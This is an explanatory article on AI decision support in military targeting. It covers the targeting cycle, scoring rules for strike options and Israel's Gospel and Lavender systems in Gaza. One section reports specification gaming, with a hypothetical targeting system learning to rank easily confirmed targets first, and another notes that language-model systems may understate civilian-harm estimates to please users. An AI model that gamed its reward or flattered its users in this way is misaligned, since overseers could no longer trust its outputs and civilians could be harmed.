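# AI decision support in military targeting and human control over strike options

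## How a strike option is prepared and where software enters

In AI decision support for military targeting, software helps a military staff choose what to attack and how, while a person keeps the final decision. The software may pick possible targets out of satellite images and intercepted messages, rank them, match them with aircraft and bombs, or estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. Together, these pieces form a strike option, which is a proposed attack that pairs a target with a weapon, a time and an estimate of the results.

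Computers in this role are not new. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that uses a fixed formula to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same input always produces the same answer. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the public debate's long focus on weapons that fire by themselves drew attention away from other military uses of AI that may matter more.

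### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gives analysis, predictions or recommendations to a person, who then decides. It does not release weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, using a target description that people set beforehand. It does not have to contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

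Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two kinds of system by how an error can lead to a death. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a soldier attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Safety therefore depends on whether that person can challenge, correct or ignore the output.

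The same system can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an operator who approves every recommendation has in practice turned a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon, even without a change of mode. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" for a similar reason, because it implies that the software strengthens the human role.

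### A fuel depot beside a housing block

Suppose an enemy armoured brigade draws its fuel from a depot at the edge of a town. The depot has six storage tanks, a pumping station and a rack where tanker lorries load. A block of flats stands across the road.

Armed forces handle such a case through the targeting cycle, the repeated sequence of setting objectives, choosing and approving targets, and assessing the strike. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (November 2021), divides the cycle into six phases. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff run a targeting school that teaches much the same phases under slightly different names. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts the American cycle for planned air strikes at 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's flying. Targets that turn up unexpectedly go through a separate, faster procedure, but few aircraft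 are kept ready for it.

**Objective.** NATO's governing council approves the broad groups of targets that its forces may attack. The joint task force commander, who runs the operation, then sets observable, measurable aims. Here the aim might be to stop the brigade moving for five days. Software has little part in this so far; Blanchard and Bruun call its use for higher-level intent more an aspiration than a fact, though computer wargames may have some indirect influence. The wording of the aim still matters, because programs used later have only the version that somebody entered, not the commander's knowledge of what it meant. "Stop the brigade for five days" and "destroy the enemy's fuel" lead to different attacks on the same depot.

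During target development, analysts establish what the depot is, where it is, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. They also look for its critical element, which NATO defines as a part essential to the target's primary function. At this depot it may be the pumping station, because the brigade needs it to get fuel out of the tanks. A validation board then checks the depot against the commander's aims and the law. The commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board can place the depot on the list of valid targets or on a restricted list, which might allow attacks only at certain hours. The block of flats belongs on the no-strike list, which covers protected places. Validation does not authorize a strike, and NATO warns that calling something a "target" does not by itself make an attack on it lawful.

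Militaries already use software extensively to prepare strike options. Blanchard and Bruun describe reported systems that nominate and rank targets by correlation, for example by flagging a person whose daily movements resemble those of known suspects. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a more modest case for software. American air planners have built their target lists mostly in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies stop matching. If intelligence officers move a site to the no-strike list while a planner works from last week's copy, the site may still be bombed. A single shared database would prevent that accident, but if its entry for the site were out of date, everyone would work from the same error.

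The officer who later approves the strike sees an entry on a list and a folder of evidence about the depot. The folder does not normally show which areas nobody searched or which suitable alternatives nobody identified. For example, it may omit a railway siding ten kilometres away that has no houses near it and is the brigade's real bottleneck.

**Choice of weapon.** Specialists call this step weaponeering. The choice depends on how much damage the commander wants. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a building, where the right weapon depends on whether the aim is to disable it temporarily, disable it permanently, or destroy what is inside. At the depot, one plan might drop four large bombs on the tanks and burn the fuel, while another might drop one small bomb on the pumping station.

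The sources differ on what software can do at this stage. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are unlikely to choose weapons reliably, and they leave that work to experienced people. They are much more hopeful about the next task, allocating aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers among hundreds of targets, because parcel companies solve a similar scheduling problem every day. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo written after American forces had used such systems in Iran, describe a system that generates complete pairings of aircraft and munitions on request. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. Neither the memo's illustration nor the start-up's advertisement is evidence that software chooses weapons well.

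**Estimate of civilian harm.** The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015, since revised) sets out the American method. Trained and certified analysts work through up to five levels, from a first look to a casualty estimate. They use reference tables that give each weapon a "collateral effects radius", roughly the distance its harmful effects reach. If the flats are within that radius, the analyst can look for a smaller weapon, a different fuse or another direction of attack. If they are still within it, the analyst uses population density tables to estimate how many people are likely to be inside. American combatant commanders must apply this method when they judge whether an attack is proportionate.

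Software can draw the circles and look up the tables quickly, and some commentators quoted by Blanchard and Bruun hope that AI will improve the estimates by mapping critical infrastructure. The approving officer, however, sees a figure, such as three expected deaths. That figure depends on an assumption about who lives across the road, which could be wrong if, for example, sixty displaced people moved into the flats last week. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add a risk specific to systems built on language models, which may produce the answers users want and so understate an awkward estimate. They list this among faults that researchers have seen in experiments and that could plausibly carry over into military use.

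**Legal review.** Three duties in the law of armed conflict bear directly on the depot.

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality: the civilian losses that attackers expect must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
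- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm, and must call off the attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm looks excessive.

If the depot also fuels the town's buses and hospital generators, it is a "dual-use" site. The lawyer must first ask whether it is a military objective, then how its loss would affect the townspeople over the following months. NATO wants legal advisers involved from the beginning and expects them to request specific intelligence. Such a request is one of the better chances to find out who is living in the flats. The advisers do not make the decision, and the commander remains responsible for it. Software can assemble the facts for the review, but it is legally disputed how far a commander may rely on it in reaching the judgement.

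**Approval.** The commander approves a prioritised list, which then counts as a formal order to attack. Authority to approve a particular engagement may rest at a lower or higher level, depending on the kind of target, the risk and the expected civilian harm. Politically sensitive targets go up to NATO's strategic level or to national governments. Staff brief the commander on alternative weapon choices "if required", especially when they cannot eliminate the danger to civilians. In a case that looks routine, the commander may therefore approve the tank strike without having compared it with the pump strike. NATO also requires formal records of decisions and advice, but it emphasises target development and the commander's decision more than the options that specialists discard in between.

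**Strike.** Subordinate commands turn the list into orders with times, routes, call signs and radio frequencies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to let them do this for air strikes almost at the push of a button. The process is already partly automated on land, where the Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision-support system, sends target data and fire orders to artillery units once a person approves. The approving officer sees the plan before it reaches the people who will carry it out, but may not see what they find on arrival. Under NATO's doctrine, they too must rely on the facts they have or should reasonably have obtained, and an attack should stop if the facts have changed.

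Plans also change late. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a target that is about to move, so the analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already in place. At the depot, this would happen if a column of lorries arrived to empty the tanks. The system might then offer an aircraft with a bigger bomb and a higher estimate of civilian deaths in the flats. The officer would have minutes to weigh the additional deaths against losing the chance to destroy the fuel.

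**Assessment.** After a strike, analysts examine what the bombs damaged, whether the depot still works and whether the brigade has stopped. They compare the actual civilian harm with the estimate and recommend whether to strike again. Software can help them interpret the images. Overhead imagery shows a burnt tank much more clearly than a brigade's fuel shortage, so analysts who rely on it may report success based on physical damage without establishing whether the brigade has stopped. Their findings then inform the next round of the targeting cycle.

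### Approving an option and shaping the set

Suppose an officer is finally shown two options on a screen or a slide. The officer can accept either or refuse both, and so is formally in control, but people or software have already determined what the two options are. If the search covered only the bombs in store at one airbase, the small bomb for the pumping station may never appear. If a filter removed every plan with less than a 90 per cent chance of success, a cautious night attack on the loading rack may have been removed without anyone noticing. The order matters too, because the officer looks first, and usually longest, at the plan at the top of the list. Blanchard and Bruun make the same point about target lists, where a system's ranking influences which targets the user sees and dwells on. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the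 human enters it".

If the screen shows "fuel depot, 94 per cent", the confidence score measures how well the image matches a category that the software has learned. It does not measure whether the flats are empty or whether the brigade still uses the depot. A high score can also accompany a wrong identification, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that image classifiers sometimes report a wrong answer with high confidence.

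Human staffs have always left out options too, including good ones, but a commander can ask a staff officer what was dropped and why, and expect some sort of answer. With software, the answer depends on whether the designers made it record discarded options and whether anyone has time to read the record. Software could also give planners more options, because it can draft plans in minutes, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that staffs could spend the time saved on exploring alternatives. They also warn that leaders may cut planning time and staff instead.

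The outcome is harder to predict because users sometimes follow a machine's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion).

### Two ends of a range

The two plans for the depot are near opposite ends of a range. Damage-maximising targeting ranks options by expected total destruction, so dropping four large bombs on six full tanks comes first. Site-specific targeting chooses a particular site for its military function and limits damage to that site, which favours dropping the small bomb on the pumps. Published doctrine does not endorse pure damage-maximising targeting. NATO commanders rank targets according to objectives and guidance while trying to limit unintended effects, and the concept of a critical element favours the narrower attack.

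Most real plans fall somewhere between the two. A staff that wants the greatest destruction may still work under a civilian-casualty threshold, the expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike is barred or needs higher approval. The narrow attack is not always the less harmful one. If repair crews replace the pumps in two days, the aircraft have to return, and each return endangers the people across the road again. If the pumps also serve the hospital, a very precise hit may do more lasting harm to the town than its small blast suggests. A program can account for these effects only if someone has included them in the measure it uses to rank the options.

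## How the scoring rule decides which option ranks first

The scoring rule is the quantity by which a system ranks options, with any penalties and limits attached to it. Whether a program that optimises a formula ranks heavy damage above restraint depends on the formula. Changing a single number in the rule can replace the deadliest strike at the top of the list with a narrower one, even though the program and data stay the same. A small model with invented options and numbers can show how a rule works, but not which rule any army uses, because armed forces keep most of the rules in their fielded systems secret.

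### The weapon-target assignment problem

The model is a simplified version of the weapon-target assignment problem, a standard problem in operations research (the applied mathematics of making the best use of limited resources). In the full problem, a planner has a stock of weapons and a list of targets, and must decide how many weapons of each kind to send against each target. *A Target-Assignment Problem* (Manne, 1958) is an early treatment.

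Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, set out the usual form. Someone gives each target a value, V, and each pairing of weapon and target a probability, p, that one such weapon destroys the target. Suppose n identical weapons go to one target and each succeeds or fails independently. The target survives only if all n fail, which gives:

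expected value destroyed = V × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The program adds up the value expected to be destroyed across all the targets and searches for the assignment of weapons that gives the highest total without exceeding the stock. Ahuja and colleagues minimise the value expected to survive, which is equivalent because the total value is fixed. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, calls the objective "maximization of expected damage".

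Each extra weapon assigned to the same target adds less to a plan's score. If a target has a value of 10 and each weapon has a 0.9 chance of destroying it, the first weapon adds 9.0 and the second only 0.9, because the first has probably destroyed the target already. The best plan usually spreads the weapons across targets, but finding it becomes very hard as the numbers of weapons and targets grow. Ahuja and colleagues report that earlier exact methods could not handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their methods solved cases with up to 80 of each, and came close to the best answer for 200 of each within seconds. An officer can recalculate the score of the plan on the screen, but cannot realistically check by hand that no better plan exists.

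People assign the values of the targets, and the standard formula has no term for civilians. When researchers add a cost, it is often the cost of the weapons. Norkin either subtracts that cost from the expected damage or caps the total spent, and *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) balances the surviving value of the targets against the cost of the weapons used. Much of this work, including Norkin's, concerns shooting down incoming attacks, which helps explain the omission of civilians. But if a planner used the same objective for strikes on a town, civilian deaths would make no difference to the ranking.

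### Three options and four rules

Suppose a staff has one weapon left and three possible strikes.

- Option A has a value of 10, a 0.9 chance of success and 12 expected civilian deaths.
- Option B has a value of 7, a 0.9 chance of success and 1 expected civilian death.
- Option C has a value of 4, a 0.95 chance of success and no expected civilian deaths.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Ranked first |
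|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | 9.0 | 6.3 | 3.8 | A |
| Expected damage, minus 0.3 per expected death | 5.4 | 6.0 | 3.8 | B |
| Expected damage, with a limit of 10 expected deaths | barred | 6.3 | 3.8 | B |
| Chance of one more target hit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | C |

The penalty in the second row sets how many points of military value offset one expected civilian death. A and B tie at a penalty of about 0.245, because A has 2.7 more points of expected damage but 11 more expected deaths. A ranks first below that penalty, B ranks first between it and 2.5, and C ranks first above 2.5. No calculation can determine the right penalty. Dillenburger (2012), in *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes*, a dissertation by a US Air Force major, calls the values that planners put on civilian objects "typically subjective".

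When the staff has plenty of weapons, a modest penalty mostly changes the order of the attacks, so putting B first does not spare the people near A. With three weapons instead of one and a penalty of 0.3 per death, A still has a positive score of 5.4, so the program selects all three targets, with 13 expected deaths. A drops out of the plan only when the penalty exceeds 0.75 per death.

### A penalty and a threshold

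A civilian-casualty threshold instead excludes any plan whose expected civilian deaths exceed a set limit, and gives the remaining plans no extra credit for lower expected deaths. With a limit of 15, A passes and stays first with its full score of 9.0. A limit of 10 excludes A, so B ranks first.

Suppose planners find two less harmful ways to carry out A. The first has 9 expected deaths and keeps the 0.9 chance of success. The second has 2 expected deaths and a 0.88 chance of success. Both pass the limit of 10, and the first ranks higher by 9.0 to 8.8, so the staff accepts seven more expected deaths for 0.2 points. With the penalty of 0.3 per expected death, the second ranks higher by 8.2 to 6.3. In practice, it may be possible to reduce expected harm substantially with little loss in the chance of success. In one of Dillenburger's worked examples, a smaller and more accurate weapon cut the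 risk to civilian objects by 75 per cent and the chance of destroying the target by only 10 per cent.

The penalty is also flawed because it sets no maximum for expected deaths. A target with a value of 100 and a 0.9 chance of success would outrank B until the expected deaths reached 280. A staff can use a limit to rule out the worst strikes and a penalty to rank the rest. Real limits, such as those reported from the war in Gaza, may also vary with the importance of the target. Lawyers dispute whether proportionality can be reduced to a calculation.

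Dillenburger tried both kinds of rule on a more realistic problem, choosing where to aim a single bomb. His simulated scene had one military target and 20 civilian objects in a square 100 metres across. When he gave destruction of the target three times the weight of harm to civilian objects, the best aimpoint was less than 3 metres from the target. Aiming there gave a 69 per cent chance of destroying the target, with expected civilian damage of 1.41 objects. He then minimised civilian damage while requiring at least a 50 per cent chance of success. The best aimpoint moved to about 8 metres from the target, and expected civilian damage fell to 1.04 objects.

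A strict limit on civilian risk can also produce an absurd plan, which meets the limit by aiming too far from the target to be lethal. In another set of trials, Dillenburger capped the civilian risk first and then looked for the most damaging aimpoint within that limit. In one scene, this aimpoint was almost 27 metres from the target, though the weapon had a lethal range of 5 metres.

### When the civilian estimate is wrong

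An error in the civilian estimate can change the ranking. With a penalty of 0.3, B leads A by 6.0 to 5.4. If displaced families have moved in next to B and the true figure is 5 expected deaths instead of 1, B's score should be 4.8, and A should lead. The program will keep recommending B until someone updates the estimate. Correcting it may not improve the outcome, since A would still kill more people. The ranking does not show whether either strike is acceptable, so someone would have to judge that separately.

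An error that changes every estimate by the same proportion can also reverse the ranking. If the method halves all the estimates, it predicts 6 deaths for A and 0.5 for B. A then leads by 7.2 to 6.15, as it would if someone had halved the penalty. A also falls below the limit of 10, so the same error makes both safeguards fail.

An error of that size is plausible. Dillenburger examined the assumption, used in official American estimates at the time, that a weapon destroys everything within a fixed radius and nothing beyond it. Over 100 random scenes, this assumption gave a civilian risk 51 per cent lower than the average of three alternatives in which the danger fades with distance, and a chance of destroying the target 37 per cent higher. Because he compared the models only with one another and not with the results of real strikes, the figures show how much estimates depend on the choice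 of assumption, but not how wrong past estimates were.

### Counting targets

The last row of the table ranks options by the chance of adding one more target to the number hit, and C comes first. The rule ignores civilians, so the apparent restraint in this ranking is accidental, and C would still rank first if forty people lived beside it.

Over a whole campaign, counting hits can also displace the military purpose. Ten weapons sent against ten sites like C should produce 9.5 hits, worth 38 points, while ten sent against ten sites like B should produce 9 hits, worth 63 points. A staff that reports hits to its commander will present the first campaign as the better one.

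Rules that count targets go back to the early years of the assignment problem. *On Optimum Target Assignments* starts with a model that scores only the number of targets destroyed, then moves to one that gives each target its own value. Dirik, a Turkish air force officer who wrote a thesis on strike planning, defined an efficient plan as one that attacks the most targets, though he also considered each target's priority and the damage wanted.

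Counts appeal to staffs partly because they are available quickly. Grieco (2026) notes in *Don't Count Launches* that evidence of a campaign's effect on the enemy's wider ability to fight typically takes weeks to months to collect. Even the count of successful strikes can be wrong. After the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, American commanders believed bombing had destroyed most of the Republican Guard. Government auditors later found that about a third of the reported strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft were uncorroborated or conflicted with other evidence.

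American forces struck more than 11,000 targets in the first 29 days of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Axios' *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran* (2026). But in July, Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) concluded that Washington's central objectives had not materialised. This shows that the number of targets struck is a poor measure of whether a war is going well. The strikes may still have been useful, and Grieco thinks they probably constrained Iran's missile and drone operations. None of this shows that a counting rule in software chose the targets.

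Commanders can change the measure of success. When General Stanley McChrystal took over in Afghanistan in 2009, he said that success would mean shielding Afghans from violence, not killing the enemy. Dillenburger quotes him to explain why civilian harm had become a planning problem. A program that ranks strike options will reflect such a change only after someone rewrites its scoring rule.

### Rules that a system learns

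Anyone can read the rule in the toy model, but a system that learns its rule from examples or rewards may end up with one that nobody intended. *Specification gaming* occurs when a system satisfies the letter of its objective but not its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so hides things under tables. The paper's 26 accounts, mostly first-hand from researchers, include a real case in which a game-playing system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game, which made it appear to succeed.

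Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how the same thing could happen in targeting. Suppose trainers reward a system when analysts confirm that a suggested target was genuine. Parked lorries in open ground are easier to confirm than a well-hidden headquarters, so the system may learn to rank the lorries first, although nobody intended or programmed it to. The example is hypothetical, and no public evidence shows that a fielded system has done this. But it follows a familiar pattern, and the resulting list would look sensible because every target on it would be real.

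Designers can also deliberately build a preference into the scoring rule. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) describes several alternative reward systems for agents in a combat simulation. One prioritizes completely defeating the enemy, another preserving the agent's own units, and a third occupying cities. An officer shown only the resulting plan would have to guess which goal the designers had rewarded.

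### Who sets the numbers

An officer who approves strikes one at a time can refuse option A whenever it appears, but someone who lowers the penalty from 0.3 to 0.2 puts A back in first place, by 6.6 to 6.1, in every case like this one. Raising the limit from 10 to 15 also readmits A in all of them, and an out-of-date population table can do the same without anyone intending it. In each case, the approving officer sees a reordered list with no indication of what changed it.

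Control over the rule, its limits and its data therefore matters as much as the approval of each strike. Real rules may contain many such numbers. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on assigning interceptors to incoming targets, describes scores built from several measurements, each with a weight that sets how much it counts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Given the arithmetic above, the Pentagon should also name the person who sets the weights.

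## Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers who took part in the bombing of Gaza say that many strikes in the first weeks of the war depended on the rating above which software marked a man as a militant and the number of civilians the army would accept killing along with him. Officers changed both numbers, sometimes within days.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants from Gaza killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) then bombed Gaza faster than in any earlier campaign there, with the help of two systems named Gospel and Lavender. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous soldiers. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is an archived copy of the main investigation. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call based that investigation on interviews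 with six intelligence officers. In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, the investigative journalist Yuval Abraham divides his sources into whistleblowers and people who talk openly because they think everything done in the war is justified. Officers who approve of a practice have little reason to invent it, though they may still generalise from their own units.

### What the two systems do

Sylvia (2025) gives the usual account, in which Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) helps to build profiles of fixed targets such as buildings, Lavender does the same for people, and staff analyse the profiles before any strike.

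The fullest account of Gospel is Dwoskin's (2024) *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. It describes Gospel as a layer on top of hundreds of predictive algorithms. One program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vetted the results, and a senior officer entered those that passed in the target bank, the military's standing list of places and people to strike.

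+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation, sorts the targets in Gaza into four groups: ordinary military targets (such as rocket launchers), tunnels, "power targets", and the homes of suspected operatives. Power targets are high-rises and public buildings, which intelligence sources said the army hits to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Gospel also recommended private homes because of who lived there, so systems that target buildings can't be clearly separated from systems that target people.

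Lavender rates how likely a person is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that it probably uses positive unlabelled learning, based on a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and a book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. This method finds traits that known militants share, then looks for those traits in a much larger population whose status is unknown. Belonging to a chat group with a known militant can raise a person's rating, as can often changing phones or addresses, which displaced families also do. Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender itself. It suspects that Gospel uses the same method, but had less information about that system.

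Lavender's rating is a guess about membership and does not measure how much a strike would destroy. According to the officers, people chose the bombs. Fire Factory is the Israeli tool that comes closest to drafting a whole strike. According to Sylvia, it was processing data to plan air strikes rapidly as early as 2021.

### From a rating to a strike

The six officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, a rating from 1 to 100. Officers then chose a cut-off. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the Unit 8200 lecturer had said at Tel Aviv University. B., a senior officer, said they lowered the cut-off for attacks on days when too few people met it, because superiors were shouting for more targets. When the army defined an operative more broadly, Lavender's list also included police officers and civil defence workers. At its peak the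 system listed 37,000 people. Israel put Hamas's membership at about 30,000, according to +972 Magazine, but Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, so the longer list does not by itself prove an error.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. If the sample represented all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

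The true error rate could be higher. Lowering the cut-off adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so an error rate measured at one cut-off does not hold for a lower one. The definition of a Hamas operative was also loose. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers. A checker who shared that definition would have counted civil defence workers as correctly identified.

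Staff then used tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, to find listed men. The programs followed the men's phones and alerted an officer when one of them entered a particular place, often his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm other technical details. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

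They also needed an estimate of how many civilians would die. Dwoskin's sources said software counted the people in an area using drone footage and phone connections to mobile masts. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like data for such estimates in the source code of an Israeli evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Masts locate a phone only roughly, and Israel had cut the power lines that people needed to charge their phones, so a crowded block could look empty.

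Three of the officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants because guided ones were expensive and scarce. An unguided bomb usually destroyed the whole house. The army had a more precise "floor bomb" for apartments in tall buildings but would not use it on junior militants, so it did not strike those who lived in high-rises.

CNN reported in December 2023 that, by American intelligence estimates, about 45 per cent of the munitions the air force had used in Gaza were unguided. In a written reply to the Guardian, which had also published the officers' claims, the IDF said that a clear majority were precision-guided and that trained pilots can drop the others accurately using the aircraft's systems. The American estimate also implies that most were guided, but by a narrow majority of about 55 per cent. Neither statement shows which type was used on the homes of junior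 militants.

Officers should have made a final check of the target's location just before the strike. The Lavender investigation found that on several occasions the army bombed a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not verified his location in real time.

### Seconds, minutes or hours

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their armed wings, so a woman on the list meant that the program had probably made a mistake. A check for a male voice would miss the error B. described as common, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man.

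The IDF denies most of this. In its reply, it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Its directives require analysts to examine every target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm. On 7 April 2024, spokesman Nadav Shoshani also defended the use of Lavender (UPI, 2024).

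The IDF's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the lecture, in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch acknowledges that he may have meant a different tool built on the same technology, but the IDF's denial covers any such system. On human checks, the IDF's reply and the officers' accounts can both be accurate, because the reply describes what the directives require and the officers describe what they did.

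Dwoskin reported in December 2024 that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Citing that article, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". It argues that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted.

The article supports them only in part. Two of its sources said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people with no confirmation at all. Another source said that at times the only check was that the target was male. This matches B.'s account, although the two groups of anonymous sources may overlap. Checks of 20 seconds probably happened, and may have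 been common for junior militants for a time, but they were probably not the general rule.

The longer each check takes, the fewer targets a staff can handle. Dwoskin puts the target centre's staff at about 300 soldiers. If they had divided Lavender's 37,000 names among themselves, vetting them would have taken each soldier about six hours at three minutes per name, or more than 600 hours at five hours per name. An army under time pressure could work through a list that long only if most of the checks were brief.

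Senior commanders could not easily make up for a cursory check, because their daily reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that the person preparing the report always knew. An internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language software failed to recognize important slang. For example, Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell which meaning a caller intended.

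### The shortage of targets

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Israel's air force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, ran out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in the 2014 war and ten days in the 2021 war. The magazine's totals for each campaign show how much the pace changed.

| Campaign in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
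| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| To 10 November 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The best-known figure for the software's output comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, who told the Israeli news site Ynet that analysts had at times created 50 targets in Gaza in a year, while the new machine produced 100 in a day. The Jewish Press (2024) dates the interview to 30 June 2023, so the figure predates the war that began that October. Kochavi was describing the fighting of May 2021 and praising a project of his own command. For the later war, the IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, but "helped" could mean anything from finding a building to updating its file.

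In the first five days, the IDF struck 2,687 targets, or about 537 a day. Dwoskin reports that the early bombing drew on a bank of targets that the military had compiled over years. When the bank ran low, the army turned to Gospel, which could quickly generate hundreds more. Over the next 30 days, the IDF struck an average of about 410 targets a day. The software therefore allowed the bombing to continue at nearly its initial rate at a point when, in 2014 or 2021, the military would have run short of targets. However, the tools in use since 2021 may also have helped fill the original bank, so software may have contributed to the early strikes too.

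A change of policy also ended the shortage of targets. In earlier wars a "human target" was a senior operative, and an officer had to prove the man's role, find his home and establish when he was there. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, whatever his rank. This created tens of thousands of new targets, far more than officers could investigate one at a time, so the army turned to software to find them. In his 2021 book, Sariel had already called people a "bottleneck" in locating and approving targets.

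### What made the strikes so destructive

Israeli officials spoke openly about damage in the first days. +972 Magazine first translated the IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari as saying on 9 October 2023, "The emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy." A later +972 Magazine article gives the emphasis as "on what causes maximum damage" and doesn't mention accuracy, so the contrast in the first version deserves some caution. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target, but that the air force had struck whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". The IDF spokesperson classed 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets as power targets. By 2 November the official line had changed, and the IDF was advertising Gospel as a source of precise strikes with "minimal damage to non-combatants".

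Hagari's remark and the first wave of strikes on power targets came before the army gave general approval to Lavender's list. The policy of striking power targets was also much older than the software. +972 Magazine dates the army's first public use of the term "power targets" to 2014 and traces the thinking behind it to the 2006 war in Lebanon.

The limits on civilian deaths rose as well. One of the six officers put the early limit for a strike on a junior militant at 20 civilians, and another put it at 15. Dwoskin reports that Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, also gives a figure of about 15, and that the New York Times had reported 20. The officers said the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on senior commanders, and about 300 in the strike on the brigade commander Ayman Nofal on 17 October.

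The earlier limits are less certain. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, said that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant, whereas a source told +972 Magazine that previous operations had allowed dozens for a senior official. Both accounts describe a steep rise. The American general Peter Gersten said that in the air war against Islamic State the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15. The IDF says that it does not approve strikes by category. It also says that its policy on who is a lawful target did not change during the war, but this does not address the claim about how many others could be killed along with the target.

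B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" because a strike was barred if the whole family was at home. The limit later went up again. He mentioned no change in the software that would explain the difference, so his testimony is close to an experiment on the effect of the limit alone.

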